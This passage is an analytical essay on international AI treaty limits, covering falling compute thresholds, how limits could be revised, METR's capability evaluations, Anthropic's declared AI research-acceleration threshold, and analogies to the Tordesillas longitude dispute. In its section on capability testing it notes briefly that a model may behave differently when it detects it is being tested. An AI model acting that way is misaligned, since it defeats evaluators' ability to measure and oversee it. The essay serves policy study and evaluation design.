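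Cheaper hardware, by contrast, lowers the price of each operation without changing how many operations a dangerous model needs. The limit still corresponds to the same level of danger, but more people can afford to exceed it. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls to a third in a year, and a dollar buys 40 percent more operations, the cost of training that model falls by a factor of 4.2 (3 × 1.4).

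### How fast the required compute falls

Suppose governments set a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP because models above it have some dangerous ability. If the compute needed for that ability falls threefold a year, then after three years it is

10²⁵ ÷ 3³ = 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

The limit would have to drop to about 4 × 10²³ to cover the same systems. The table shows the same calculation for other published rates.

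| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis of the estimate | Limit after one year | Limit after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Algorithms alone, with data and model size fixed | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 times | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess for all training | 10²⁴ | 10²² |
| 16 times | Catching up, 2023–2025, median | 6.3 × 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²¹ |
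| 60 times | Catching up, 2023–2025, weighted average | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ |

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest rate. That rate excludes the effect of better data, so it is closer to a minimum for the whole effect than to a competing estimate of it.

The two highest come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each score on an index that averages ten common AI tests, Scher tracked the least compute any model had yet needed to reach it, and fitted a line to the decline over time. The rates ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The 30,000-fold rate came from models released within seven months of one another, which is too short a period to justify extending that rate, or an average that includes it, over three years. At 60-fold a year, a single H100 could train the dangerous model in about 32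 hours by the end of the third year.

Critics objected in the comments that some of the starting models had used more compute than they needed, which made later ones look efficient. Scher removed the two models in question and got falls of 44-fold and 16-fold. Other objections are harder to answer, such as the objection that developers may tune newer models to the tests. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200. A critic who called the method unreliable still forecast about a 13-fold fall for one score, so threefold is probably too low an estimate for catching up with an existing model.

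Ho's survey of the literature found error ranges from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Developers seldom publish their training compute, and models soon get nearly full marks on any one test, which makes long trends hard to measure. Ho's own 80 percent range is 2-fold to 50-fold a year. In one direct comparison, a recent OpenAI model did much better than GPT-3 on a standard test after about the same amount of training compute, which works out to between 2-fold and 5-fold a year.

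All these rates come from years when developers were free to build ever larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the gains it measured to a new model design called the transformer and a better balance between model size and data, both of which help more as training runs grow. In one comparison, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. The 88 percent figure is uncertain because the study extrapolates from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs of 10²³.

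If it is broadly right, a ban on large runs would itself slow the fall, because developers could not get the gains that depend on scale. They would also have no new, larger models to distil. But they could still distil existing large models, and AI systems that do AI research might find improvements faster than people have.

### The price of a score

A widely quoted figure of 13-fold a year instead measures the fall in the cost of running a model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of running a model that could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For one science exam, it fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

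Roodman and Bye's figure of 13-fold a year is for the price of using a model, so a drafter who lowered a training limit at that rate would be using the wrong quantity. The price depends on hardware, competition and profit margins as well as on algorithms. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate these influences. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, it looked only at open models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which left a gain of about threefold a year.

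Even as a measure of price, the 13-fold figure depends on the method. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of more than 3,000 models for quality and found that they only about halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens to finish it. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score, which probably explains part of the gap. Prices still matter to a treaty, since cheap inference makes it easier to get more capability from a model under the training limit.

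### A filter or a ban

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the first full case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She called the link between a model's compute and its dangers "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and thought governments overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. A fixed threshold would therefore soon be set at the wrong level. Cohere has an interest in lighter rules, but its policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, suggests adjusting thresholds over time as one remedy.

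Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, replied that Hooker had misjudged what a threshold is for. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for risk. But a regulator can estimate compute before training starts, which is impossible for a model's abilities, and can use it to select a few well-funded developers for a closer look. Test results would then determine which precautions each model needs. If a model proved harmless, its developer could drop the precautions.

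This argument supports the European rule much more than it supports a treaty ban. When a filter catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money. A ban stops the model from being built, so nobody can test it and correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler themselves say that compute alone should generally not decide which safety measures a developer must take. A government that wants a ban has to argue separately that the tests come too late or miss too much.

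Events since 2024 have supported Hooker's side on some points. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute, since later training usually used about 1 percent of the total. They also did not expect improvements after pre-training to let a model skip several generations. Reasoning models have made that advice look dated, and Ho notes that abilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. A compute threshold can also miss specialised models. ESM3, a biology model, was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could still place it under the stricter rules, using its power to designate individual models below the threshold.

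New evidence also supports the filter. Scher's fast rates describe how quickly others catch up after somebody has reached a given score. If many gains depend on scale, the largest training runs should usually reach that score first. A filter would then still catch most new dangers when they first appear, but it would miss later models that pose the same dangers with less compute.

Heim and Koessler point out that falling compute requirements are a reason to lower a compute threshold, while a growing number of small developers above it, or evidence that the models it covers are safe, is a reason to raise it. A treaty that says only that its limit should reflect "technological developments" would support either change, so the text has to name the danger the limit is meant to track. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that lawmakers should be able to replace the metric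 as well as change the number.

### Who can change the number

Governments have to lower the limit before anyone trains a dangerous model, because lowering it afterwards would not bring the model back under control. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training may take 10,000 chips or more, but running the trained model takes only a few, and no government can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

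Negotiators can provide for revision in several ways, and each gives a different party the power to block it.

| Method | Who can block a change | What happens if they do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Any party can block a correction to the schedule | The limit keeps falling at the agreed rate |
| Expert body, by majority | Enough members to deny a majority | The old limit stays |
| Expert body, by consensus | Any party | The old limit stays |
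| Renegotiation | Any party, or a legislature that must ratify | The old limit stays |
| Expiry unless renewed | Any party | There is no limit |

A fixed schedule for lowering the limit is the hardest to obstruct, but negotiators have to guess how fast the compute needed to train a dangerous model will fall. If they choose threefold a year and the true rate is tenfold, the limit will be 37 times too high after three years. If the true rate is 1.6-fold, the limit will be 6.6 times too low and will forbid models that nobody meant to ban. Negotiators could instead set a fixed limit ten times lower than seems necessary, but that margin would last two years at threefold and one year at tenfold.

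Some writers would adjust the limit for progress, as governments adjust pensions for inflation. The treaty would set it at, say, 10²⁵ FLOP "of 2023-level effective compute". *The role of compute thresholds* objects that there is no agreed way to calculate this. Published rates of progress range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold, so each government could choose the one that suited it, much as Castile's experts considered choosing a convenient number of leagues to a degree.

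An expert body can adjust a compute limit in response to new evidence. The treaty plan in *Taking control* (2023) gives an international organisation the job of updating its limits as algorithms improve. In the EU, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note, the Commission can change the threshold without full approval by Parliament, although Parliament or the member governments can still object. But a body with the power to revise a limit may not do so on time. *The role of compute thresholds* cites a survey in which American agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a set interval for doing so. The body also needs protection from the governments that create it, since they can take its power away. President Biden's 2023 order on AI let his commerce secretary update a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the whole order.

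On a panel of experts from rival powers, the voting rule would matter more than the experts' skill. The twelve experts at Badajoz split six against six over which island to measure from. If a similar panel needed consensus to lower a compute limit, a government that wanted a high limit could block the change just by telling its experts to disagree.

Renegotiation is even slower. The United States and the Soviet Union took 16 years to bring the Threshold Test Ban Treaty into force with new measuring rules, and they never changed the treaty's limit. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of about 43 million in that time.

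An expiry date forces governments to decide about the limit by then, but a government that wants no limit can get its way by waiting. New START's limits and inspections ended when the treaty expired.

Drafters could avoid much of this by changing what happens when the parties disagree. The limit could fall on a schedule unless the expert body votes to hold it or to choose another rate. A government that wanted a higher limit would then have to win votes instead of just withholding its own. Any expiry date in the treaty could apply only to the limit, so that a lower one would replace it and inspections would continue. Governments that expect to lead in AI would resist such terms, and any party could still withdraw.

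Even a well-designed schedule for lowering the limit eventually fails if the limit drops below what inspectors can check. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, a model that once took 10²⁵ FLOP to train takes 10²⁴ about two years later, and a site too small to find could do that much computation within a year. Barnett therefore thinks that holding AI back for more than a few months would also require restrictions on research into more efficient training. Inspectors could interview the fairly small number of people able to do this research, but they would have to trust that no government was hiding a classified programme. Interviews would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

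## Measuring capability instead

A limit on what AI systems can do would not need lowering as training became more efficient. If governments banned models that can break into a well-defended computer network without help, the ban would cover such a model whether it took 10²⁶ FLOP to train or 10²³. It would also apply directly to the ability the governments fear. But nobody can test a model before it exists, whereas a developer can forecast its training compute, and the results of testing the finished model are uncertain.

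### How a test of ability works

An evaluator chooses a set of tasks, gives the model tools, such as a program for running code, and limits its time and number of attempts. A person or another program then scores the results. A treaty would have to fix all these conditions, because changing any of them can change a model's score.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models, converts the scores into a length of time. It records how long people take to do each task, most of them in software, and then gives the tasks to models. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, so METR can fit a curve to the results:

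chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)ᵏ)

The time horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and k describes how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With k = 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would complete half of four-hour tasks, 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. A treaty that banned "a four-hour horizon" would have to state the success rate too, because at 80 percent this model's horizon is one hour.

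The result of a capability test also depends on the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a task once in 20 tries on average, a single attempt will probably make it look incapable. In 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent, and an intruder needs to get into a network only once. Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording the instructions can also change a result significantly.

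Evaluators therefore work hard to draw out a model's full ability, but they can't tell when they have reached it. A test shows what a model did under certain conditions, and someone with better tools may get more out of it a month later. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

### Margins of error

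METR's published confidence intervals are wide. In November 2025 it estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In February 2026 it estimated 14.5 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours.

Suppose a treaty had banned models with a horizon above 48 hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was well under that limit, but the top of the interval was above it, so the model would have failed if its developer had to show that the whole interval complied. Miotti and Wasil, whose treaty proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, so a poor measurement would count against the developer.

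The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide partly because the model could complete nearly all of METR's tasks. Such a test, which evaluators call saturated, shows that a model's ability is near or above the top of the scale, but not how far above. If a treaty set a limit beyond the hardest available task, nobody could measure whether a model had reached it until someone wrote harder tasks. Timing a person on a month-long task also means paying them for a month of work.

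Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that in November METR added much longer tasks, for which human completion times were estimated. It also says that the leading models' horizon doubled every four months in the original plot. At that rate, the interval for Opus 4.6, which spans a factor of 16, covers four doublings, or 16 months of progress.

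Some of the uncertainty comes from the human completion times, because METR averages the times of people who completed a task and treats the result as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a writer on the forum LessWrong, reran the analysis without that assumption, and the confidence intervals grew by 14 percent. Counting the people who tried and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If the human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person usually differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, or nearly five months of progress.

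The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. Evaluators therefore know the trend in capability much better than the level, which is a problem for treaty drafters, who would naturally set a limit at a level.

The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between two and 30 minutes, a small error in a model's measured ability also becomes a large error in its time horizon, much as a small error in the Moon's position became a large error in longitude.

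These problems are worst for AI's ability to do AI research, the ability that most worries some governments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's capability update for November, reports that such abilities are "getting harder to measure". The LessWrong commenter wunan noted that an Anthropic system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) had described all the company's tests of this ability as close to saturation. The same card reported that heavy users typically thought AI had doubled their output. Wunan did not believe them, because an earlier METR study had found that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

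### One model, several verdicts

The same model can look excellent or inadequate depending on the tasks used to test it. In late 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's index, which combines many test scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested both and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

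METR found a similar gap. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI also said its models did worse on work its employees had assigned than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

Much of this gap probably comes from how developers train models. A computer can check whether a program runs or a sum is right, so reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics. It works less well where success is vague or takes months to show, as with choosing a research direction. A treaty limit based on checkable tasks would be easier to apply, but results on those tasks would tend to overstate what a model can do in other work. A limit based on tasks graded by judgement would need human graders, and the parties would have to agree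 on who they were.

Developers and outside evaluators can also disagree about whether the evidence supports a conclusion. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### The threshold Anthropic declared met

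In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy on AI speeding up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms. Anthropic meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of improvement, so that one year brings as much progress as two would have brought before. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

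This wording is fairly careful, but it still leaves a lot to the judgment of whoever does the measuring. Progress has no natural unit, and part of the baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Nobody can observe that pace, because AI is already helping.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate of just under two. The company thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

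METR read both versions and calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. The public wording was defensible, but a reader would hardly have guessed from it that the estimate was so close to two.

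METR also spent 11 weeks inside the company, from August to late October. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) collects the figures behind that conclusion, and the table compares them with the threshold. The index is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's.

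| Measurement | Speed-up | Compared with a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising | Could be either side |
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Could be either side |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 | Could be either side |
| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 | Under |

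METR was not sure why including other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate for Anthropic's models alone was about 1.7 until METR added recent models that the company had used only internally. An outsider who could test only the public models would have missed part of the acceleration.

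METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. If the index is right and the extra 0.9 is simply divided in that proportion, AI's share is 0.72, for a factor of 1.72. Under Anthropic's policy, the whole speed-up counts toward the threshold as long as AI accounts for a substantial part of it, so the relevant figure is 1.9. If only AI's contribution counted, the company would be further from the threshold.

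Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent outside readers from checking the central finding. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Even with full access, METR found that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

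Five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic changed its S-1, the document a company files with the American regulator before selling shares to the public. Zinner compares the three versions. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on anything it had seen in its current models.

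A day earlier, Anthropic had reported in the system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest model, that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the company's research. In its pre-release evaluation of Mythos 5.2 (2026), METR had also judged that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

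Anthropic had a good reason to base its decision on expectations. Test scores improve only after the research that produced the model is finished, so a company that waits for higher scores will act late. But the filing does not say which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much faster progress would become, or when.

A word like "expect" can work in a company's own policy, where the company is free to be cautious, but it would be a weak term in a treaty. A government that had to stop training once it expected a doubling would have an incentive to lower its forecast slightly, and its rivals could not verify what it expected.

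Both organisations had interests at stake. Anthropic was about to go public, so it had reasons both to impress investors with its progress and to disclose its risks fully. METR took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models and acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These disclosures make the report more credible, but under a treaty a rival government would be unlikely to accept them in place of the evidence.

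### Words a test can decide

Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms people at almost all intellectual work. Nobody could test whether a model fits that description without first specifying which people, which tasks and how large a lead. Any list of tasks would leave out most intellectual work, and the choice of tasks would affect the result. Today's best models would come much closer to the threshold on a list of programming problems than on a list that also included designing useful experiments.

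The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. The precursor ban is more promising because testers can check whether a model has a trait if the law defines that trait by what the model does. But they can't test whether the trait is a precursor, because nobody has observed superintelligence develop. Legislators would have to stipulate the link, as the kings of Spain and Portugal stipulated the position of the Moluccas in 1529.

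If they choose traits that ordinary systems share, the ban will cover far more than superintelligence. The American magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. AI already does part of this work, so a ban would need to specify how large a part is too large. METR's figures show how hard AI's share is to measure, even from inside the company.

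The table sorts wording of this kind, including terms from the lists of dangerous abilities and the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review.

| Wording | Could a test decide it? | What the drafter would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive hacking | Yes | The target networks, the tools, the number of attempts and the success rate |
| Copying itself to other computers | Yes, on a closed network | The defences it must get past |
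| Long-term planning | Partly | The length of task and the success rate |
| Persuasion | Partly, with volunteers | The audience, the subject and the size of the effect |
| Recursive self-improvement | Partly | The baseline and the share of the work that AI may do |
| Abilities "expected to exceed GPT-4" | Not as written | A score on a fixed test, in place of an expectation |
| Political strategy | No | Which outcomes would show it |
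| "Unacceptable" risk | No | Who decides |
| Superintelligence | No | Which people, which tasks and how large a lead |

Where the answer is no, the parties could still appoint a panel to decide, but they would be relying on its judgement rather than a measurement.

### How close this is to longitude in 1524

Measuring a model's general ability in 2026 is much like measuring longitude in 1524, when each side brought its own globe. There are rival methods, and Epoch AI used four measures in a study of whether progress had sped up, including its own index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. Analysts also have no agreed baseline for "twice as fast", because it depends on which years and whose models they include. Developers run many of the tests on their own models and can decide how much of the evidence anyone else sees.

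General capability is in one way harder to measure than longitude. The Moluccas had a true longitude, and later astronomers could find it and show whether Spain or Portugal had been right. A model has no single level of general ability to find, because the result depends on which tasks the evaluators chose and which tools they allowed. Better evaluation can reduce the error for a given set of tasks, but it cannot show that they were the right tasks.

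Evaluators have a large advantage over sixteenth-century astronomers because they can repeat their work. San Martín measured longitude about six times in a whole voyage. An evaluator can run the same test on the same model thousands of times, then change one condition and run it again. A second evaluator can do the same.

Another government could do this only if it had the right model. Scher and Thiergart list three requirements for checking a foreign country's evaluations: the model tested must be the one in use, the process must be secure for both sides, and the tests must work. Without the first, a country could submit a weaker version. They suggest running the test inside a chip's sealed area, which could confirm that the model's files match those in use without revealing them, provided the chip is secure enough. But they warn that solving these problems would not help much if the tests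 were poor.

### What testers can already do

Narrow AI abilities are easier to measure than longitude was in 1524. A treaty that named a set of test networks, a list of tools and a number of attempts would set a limit closer to the 150-kiloton cap on underground nuclear tests than to the Tordesillas line. Two evaluators could follow the same instructions and expect similar results, and repeated runs would let them estimate a margin of error. The AI Security Institute already tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. The parties would still have to replace the tests as models improved, and keep the new ones secret so that developers could not train on them.

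Dangerous biological ability is harder to measure because nobody can ask a model to help make a real weapon, so many tests ask questions about biology instead. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, points out that a model that fails such a test is probably safe in this respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Knowing the answers is different from guiding a beginner through laboratory work. A failure is reassuring only if the evaluators tried hard to draw out the ability, but if they did, they can use the test to clear weaker models cheaply.

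For the others, Righetti suggests working backwards from a result that would persuade a sceptical politician, such as one from a randomised trial with non-experts. Researchers could give half the volunteers an AI model and compare how many in each half complete a harmless task that requires similar skills. If one in 20 succeeded without AI and one in four with it, a trial with about 50 people in each group would detect the difference four times in five. Such a trial is expensive for a routine check, but it costs little compared with training a leading model. The result would also be a number that both governments could reproduce with their own volunteers.

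Even research speed is becoming easier to measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make an AI training script run faster, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This is better evidence than asking people how much faster they feel, because random assignment removes the effect of keener researchers choosing better models. But the pilot covered only one task, and it compared two models with each other, so it does not show how fast the work would go without AI.

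Independent analysts can now find errors too. Fithian and ErnestScribbler each reanalysed METR's time horizons, and Fithian's version predicted results better. ErnestScribbler also pointed out that if METR had given the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, even the doubling time could be wrong. Only METR could test for this bias, and ErnestScribbler asked it for the data needed to check.

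## When a vague term is worth signing

Spain and Portugal were better off agreeing to a vague line in 1494 than getting a precise one after a war. If they had refused to sign until somebody could find longitude at sea, they would have waited more than 250 years. In 1493, John II was already preparing a fleet, and The American Surveyor describes the Portuguese as threatening war over the pope's line. A further papal grant that September made matters worse by extending Spain's rights as far as India, which Portugal had spent decades trying to reach.

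The two crowns had already used a line that they could measure. Their treaty of 1479 divided the Atlantic at the Canary Islands by latitude, which was easy to find even then, as Duve points out in *El Tratado de Tordesillas* (2017). But the islands Columbus had reached all lie south of the Canaries, so on John's reading that line gave them all to Portugal, and Spain had no reason to accept it. People who draft AI limits may also have to choose between a measurable term and one that everyone will sign.

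### Did vagueness keep the peace?

The historian J. H. Parry, whom popular accounts of the treaty often quote, argued in *The Age of Reconnaissance* (1963) that the two crowns knew nobody could locate "so vague a boundary" accurately, and that "each thought that the other was deceived". There is good evidence that they knew, since Ferdinand and Isabella were already calling the task of locating the line very difficult two months after the signing. It is harder to believe that each thought it had deceived the other, because the Spanish monarchs then asked Columbus and Ferrer for help in finding the line and agreed with Portugal to convene experts on a method. They would have had little reason to look for an accurate answer if they thought they had tricked Portugal.

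The two crowns were negotiating about the line again within a year of the treaty. Older writers nonetheless praised the treaty as good statesmanship. Washington Irving's *The Life and Voyages of Christopher Columbus* concedes that the survey never took place, but is too generous in saying that the treaty "prevented all further discussions".

Duve's account suggests a plainer explanation. The treaty probably held because the vague part of it covered ocean that nobody was fighting over. In 1494 the crowns were settling their rights in the Atlantic, and the places they cared about lay far from the line. Portugal needed room for the *volta do mar*, a wide swing into the ocean to catch favourable winds, according to Cambridge University Library's *Splitting the world in two* (2019). Spain needed Columbus's islands, hundreds of leagues further west. Moving the line 100 leagues in either direction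 would have deprived neither crown of anything it knew about.

Some historians suspect that Portugal already knew of land in the west when it asked for the line to be moved. They rely on circumstantial evidence, such as how far south Cabral's fleet was when it reached Brazil in 1500. If they are right, the vagueness helped the side that knew more. In an AI agreement, the side that knows more would be the governments with the leading developers.

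### Leaving a term open on purpose

Diplomats speak of constructive ambiguity when negotiators knowingly choose words that each side can read in its own way. YaleGlobal's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* argues that this can do good if both sides consent to it. In the 1972 Shanghai Communiqué, for example, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan without endorsing it, and the two governments built their relations on that wording. Ambiguity worked less well in the UN Security Council's 1967 resolution calling on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war, because governments still disagree about whether this means all of them.

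Economists explain open terms differently. A contract is incomplete if it does not specify what should happen in every situation. Oliver Hart and others argued that parties may sensibly leave a gap even for a situation they foresee, because they can observe some things that they could not prove to a judge. A publisher and an author may both know that a manuscript is poor without being able to prove it in court, so a clause requiring a good book would add little. They do better to agree on who decides, perhaps by letting the publisher reject the manuscript as long as the author keeps the advance.

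Few treaties have a judge who can enforce them, so what the parties can observe matters more than what they can prove. In 1494 neither crown could observe where the line ran. With AI, what governments can observe depends on how a developer uses its model. If a company sells a model that is very good at hacking, every government can see this without agreeing on a score, and a loosely worded ban might be enough to start a serious conversation. If the company uses the model only internally, a rival government may see nothing, and the same ban would achieve little.

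Political scientists have also defended imprecise treaties. In *The Continent of International Law*, a study based on a random sample of agreements, Koremenos argues that governments that intend to cooperate can rationally choose imprecise terms. But negotiators can also make a treaty flexible with time limits, escape clauses and rights of withdrawal, which the legal scholar Laurence Helfer compares to insurance policies against commitments that turn out badly. A drafter who is unsure about the future can therefore write a precise limit and give it an expiry date.

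In Kassab's model of environmental agreements, in *Agree to Disagree?*, vague terms attract more members than precise ones when countries are about equally able to carry out a treaty. Precise terms attract more when a few countries are far more capable than the rest. AI computing is concentrated in a few countries, although owning chips is not the same as being able to carry out a treaty.

### General words and vague words

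Some kinds of imprecise wording hold up much better over time than others. *Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) distinguishes vague terms, which have unclear boundaries, from general terms, which cover a broad category. An 1885 park rule against "horse-drawn carriages" would not have covered the motor car, invented a year later, but a general rule against "vehicles" would have.

Canfil finds the same pattern in the law on chemical weapons. Governments applied the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has about 350 words, to one new weapon after another for five decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is more than 200 pages long, and its members had to amend it formally to cover novichok nerve agents.

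Canfil also ran an experiment with 450 law students and lawyers. They advised an imaginary government on whether a new satellite counted towards a treaty limit of 1,000 per country. Canfil randomly varied the treaty's wording, how novel the satellite was and whether the government wanted a permissive answer. General wording tended to make participants' interpretations more alike, even when the government's interests pulled the other way. But the case was fictional, and all the participants had links to American law schools. Lawyers can also agree on what a rule covers even if no one can measure it.

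The European Commission's rule that developers should count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities is general, so it would cover training methods not yet invented. Governments could disagree from the start about what a ban on "unacceptable" risk prohibits, because the term is vague.

### When checking costs too much

A government that insists on measurable terms will usually want to check them, and the checks can prevent an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections reveal whether a country is cheating but may also expose its weaknesses. If a rival could gain more by exploiting those weaknesses than by keeping the agreement, the country will refuse inspections.

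Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government feared the United States would use them to overthrow it. Inspections of AI data centres could raise the same fear. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma, in which governments want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones.

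Coe and Vaynman's model also shows when a country can do without inspections. If future gains count as much as present ones, an agreement can hold when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together would lose if the agreement collapsed, G is how much better off a successful cheat is than one who is caught and punished, and k is what a side gives up to make an attempt.

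With invented values of 100 for S and 2 for k, the other side needs only an 8 percent chance of detecting an attempt if λ is 0.05 and G is 300. It needs a 53 percent chance if cheating is twice as likely to succeed and brings twice the gain.

A vague term makes detection less likely, because a government may see exactly what its rival did and still not know whether it was a breach. That does little harm when cheating is slow and brings a small reward. But the model leaves out false accusations, which vague wording would also make more common.

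### What the Moluccas changed

In 1494 Spain and Portugal had little to gain by cheating, because nobody knew of anything valuable near the line. Cheating was also slow, since news of a distant landing took months to reach home. If a dispute did arise, the two crowns could settle it with money.

In the Moluccas, the first two conditions no longer held. Cloves grew nowhere else, and after Magellan's voyage the rival crews were living on neighbouring islands. Duve describes how mapmakers' growing knowledge of the globe also led people to reinterpret the treaty's Atlantic boundary as a cut through the whole world, "like an orange". Money was the only remaining way to settle the dispute, and it worked in 1529 partly because the kings were close. Charles had married John III's sister Isabella in 1526, and Princeton University Library dates Charles's search for a practical solution from then.

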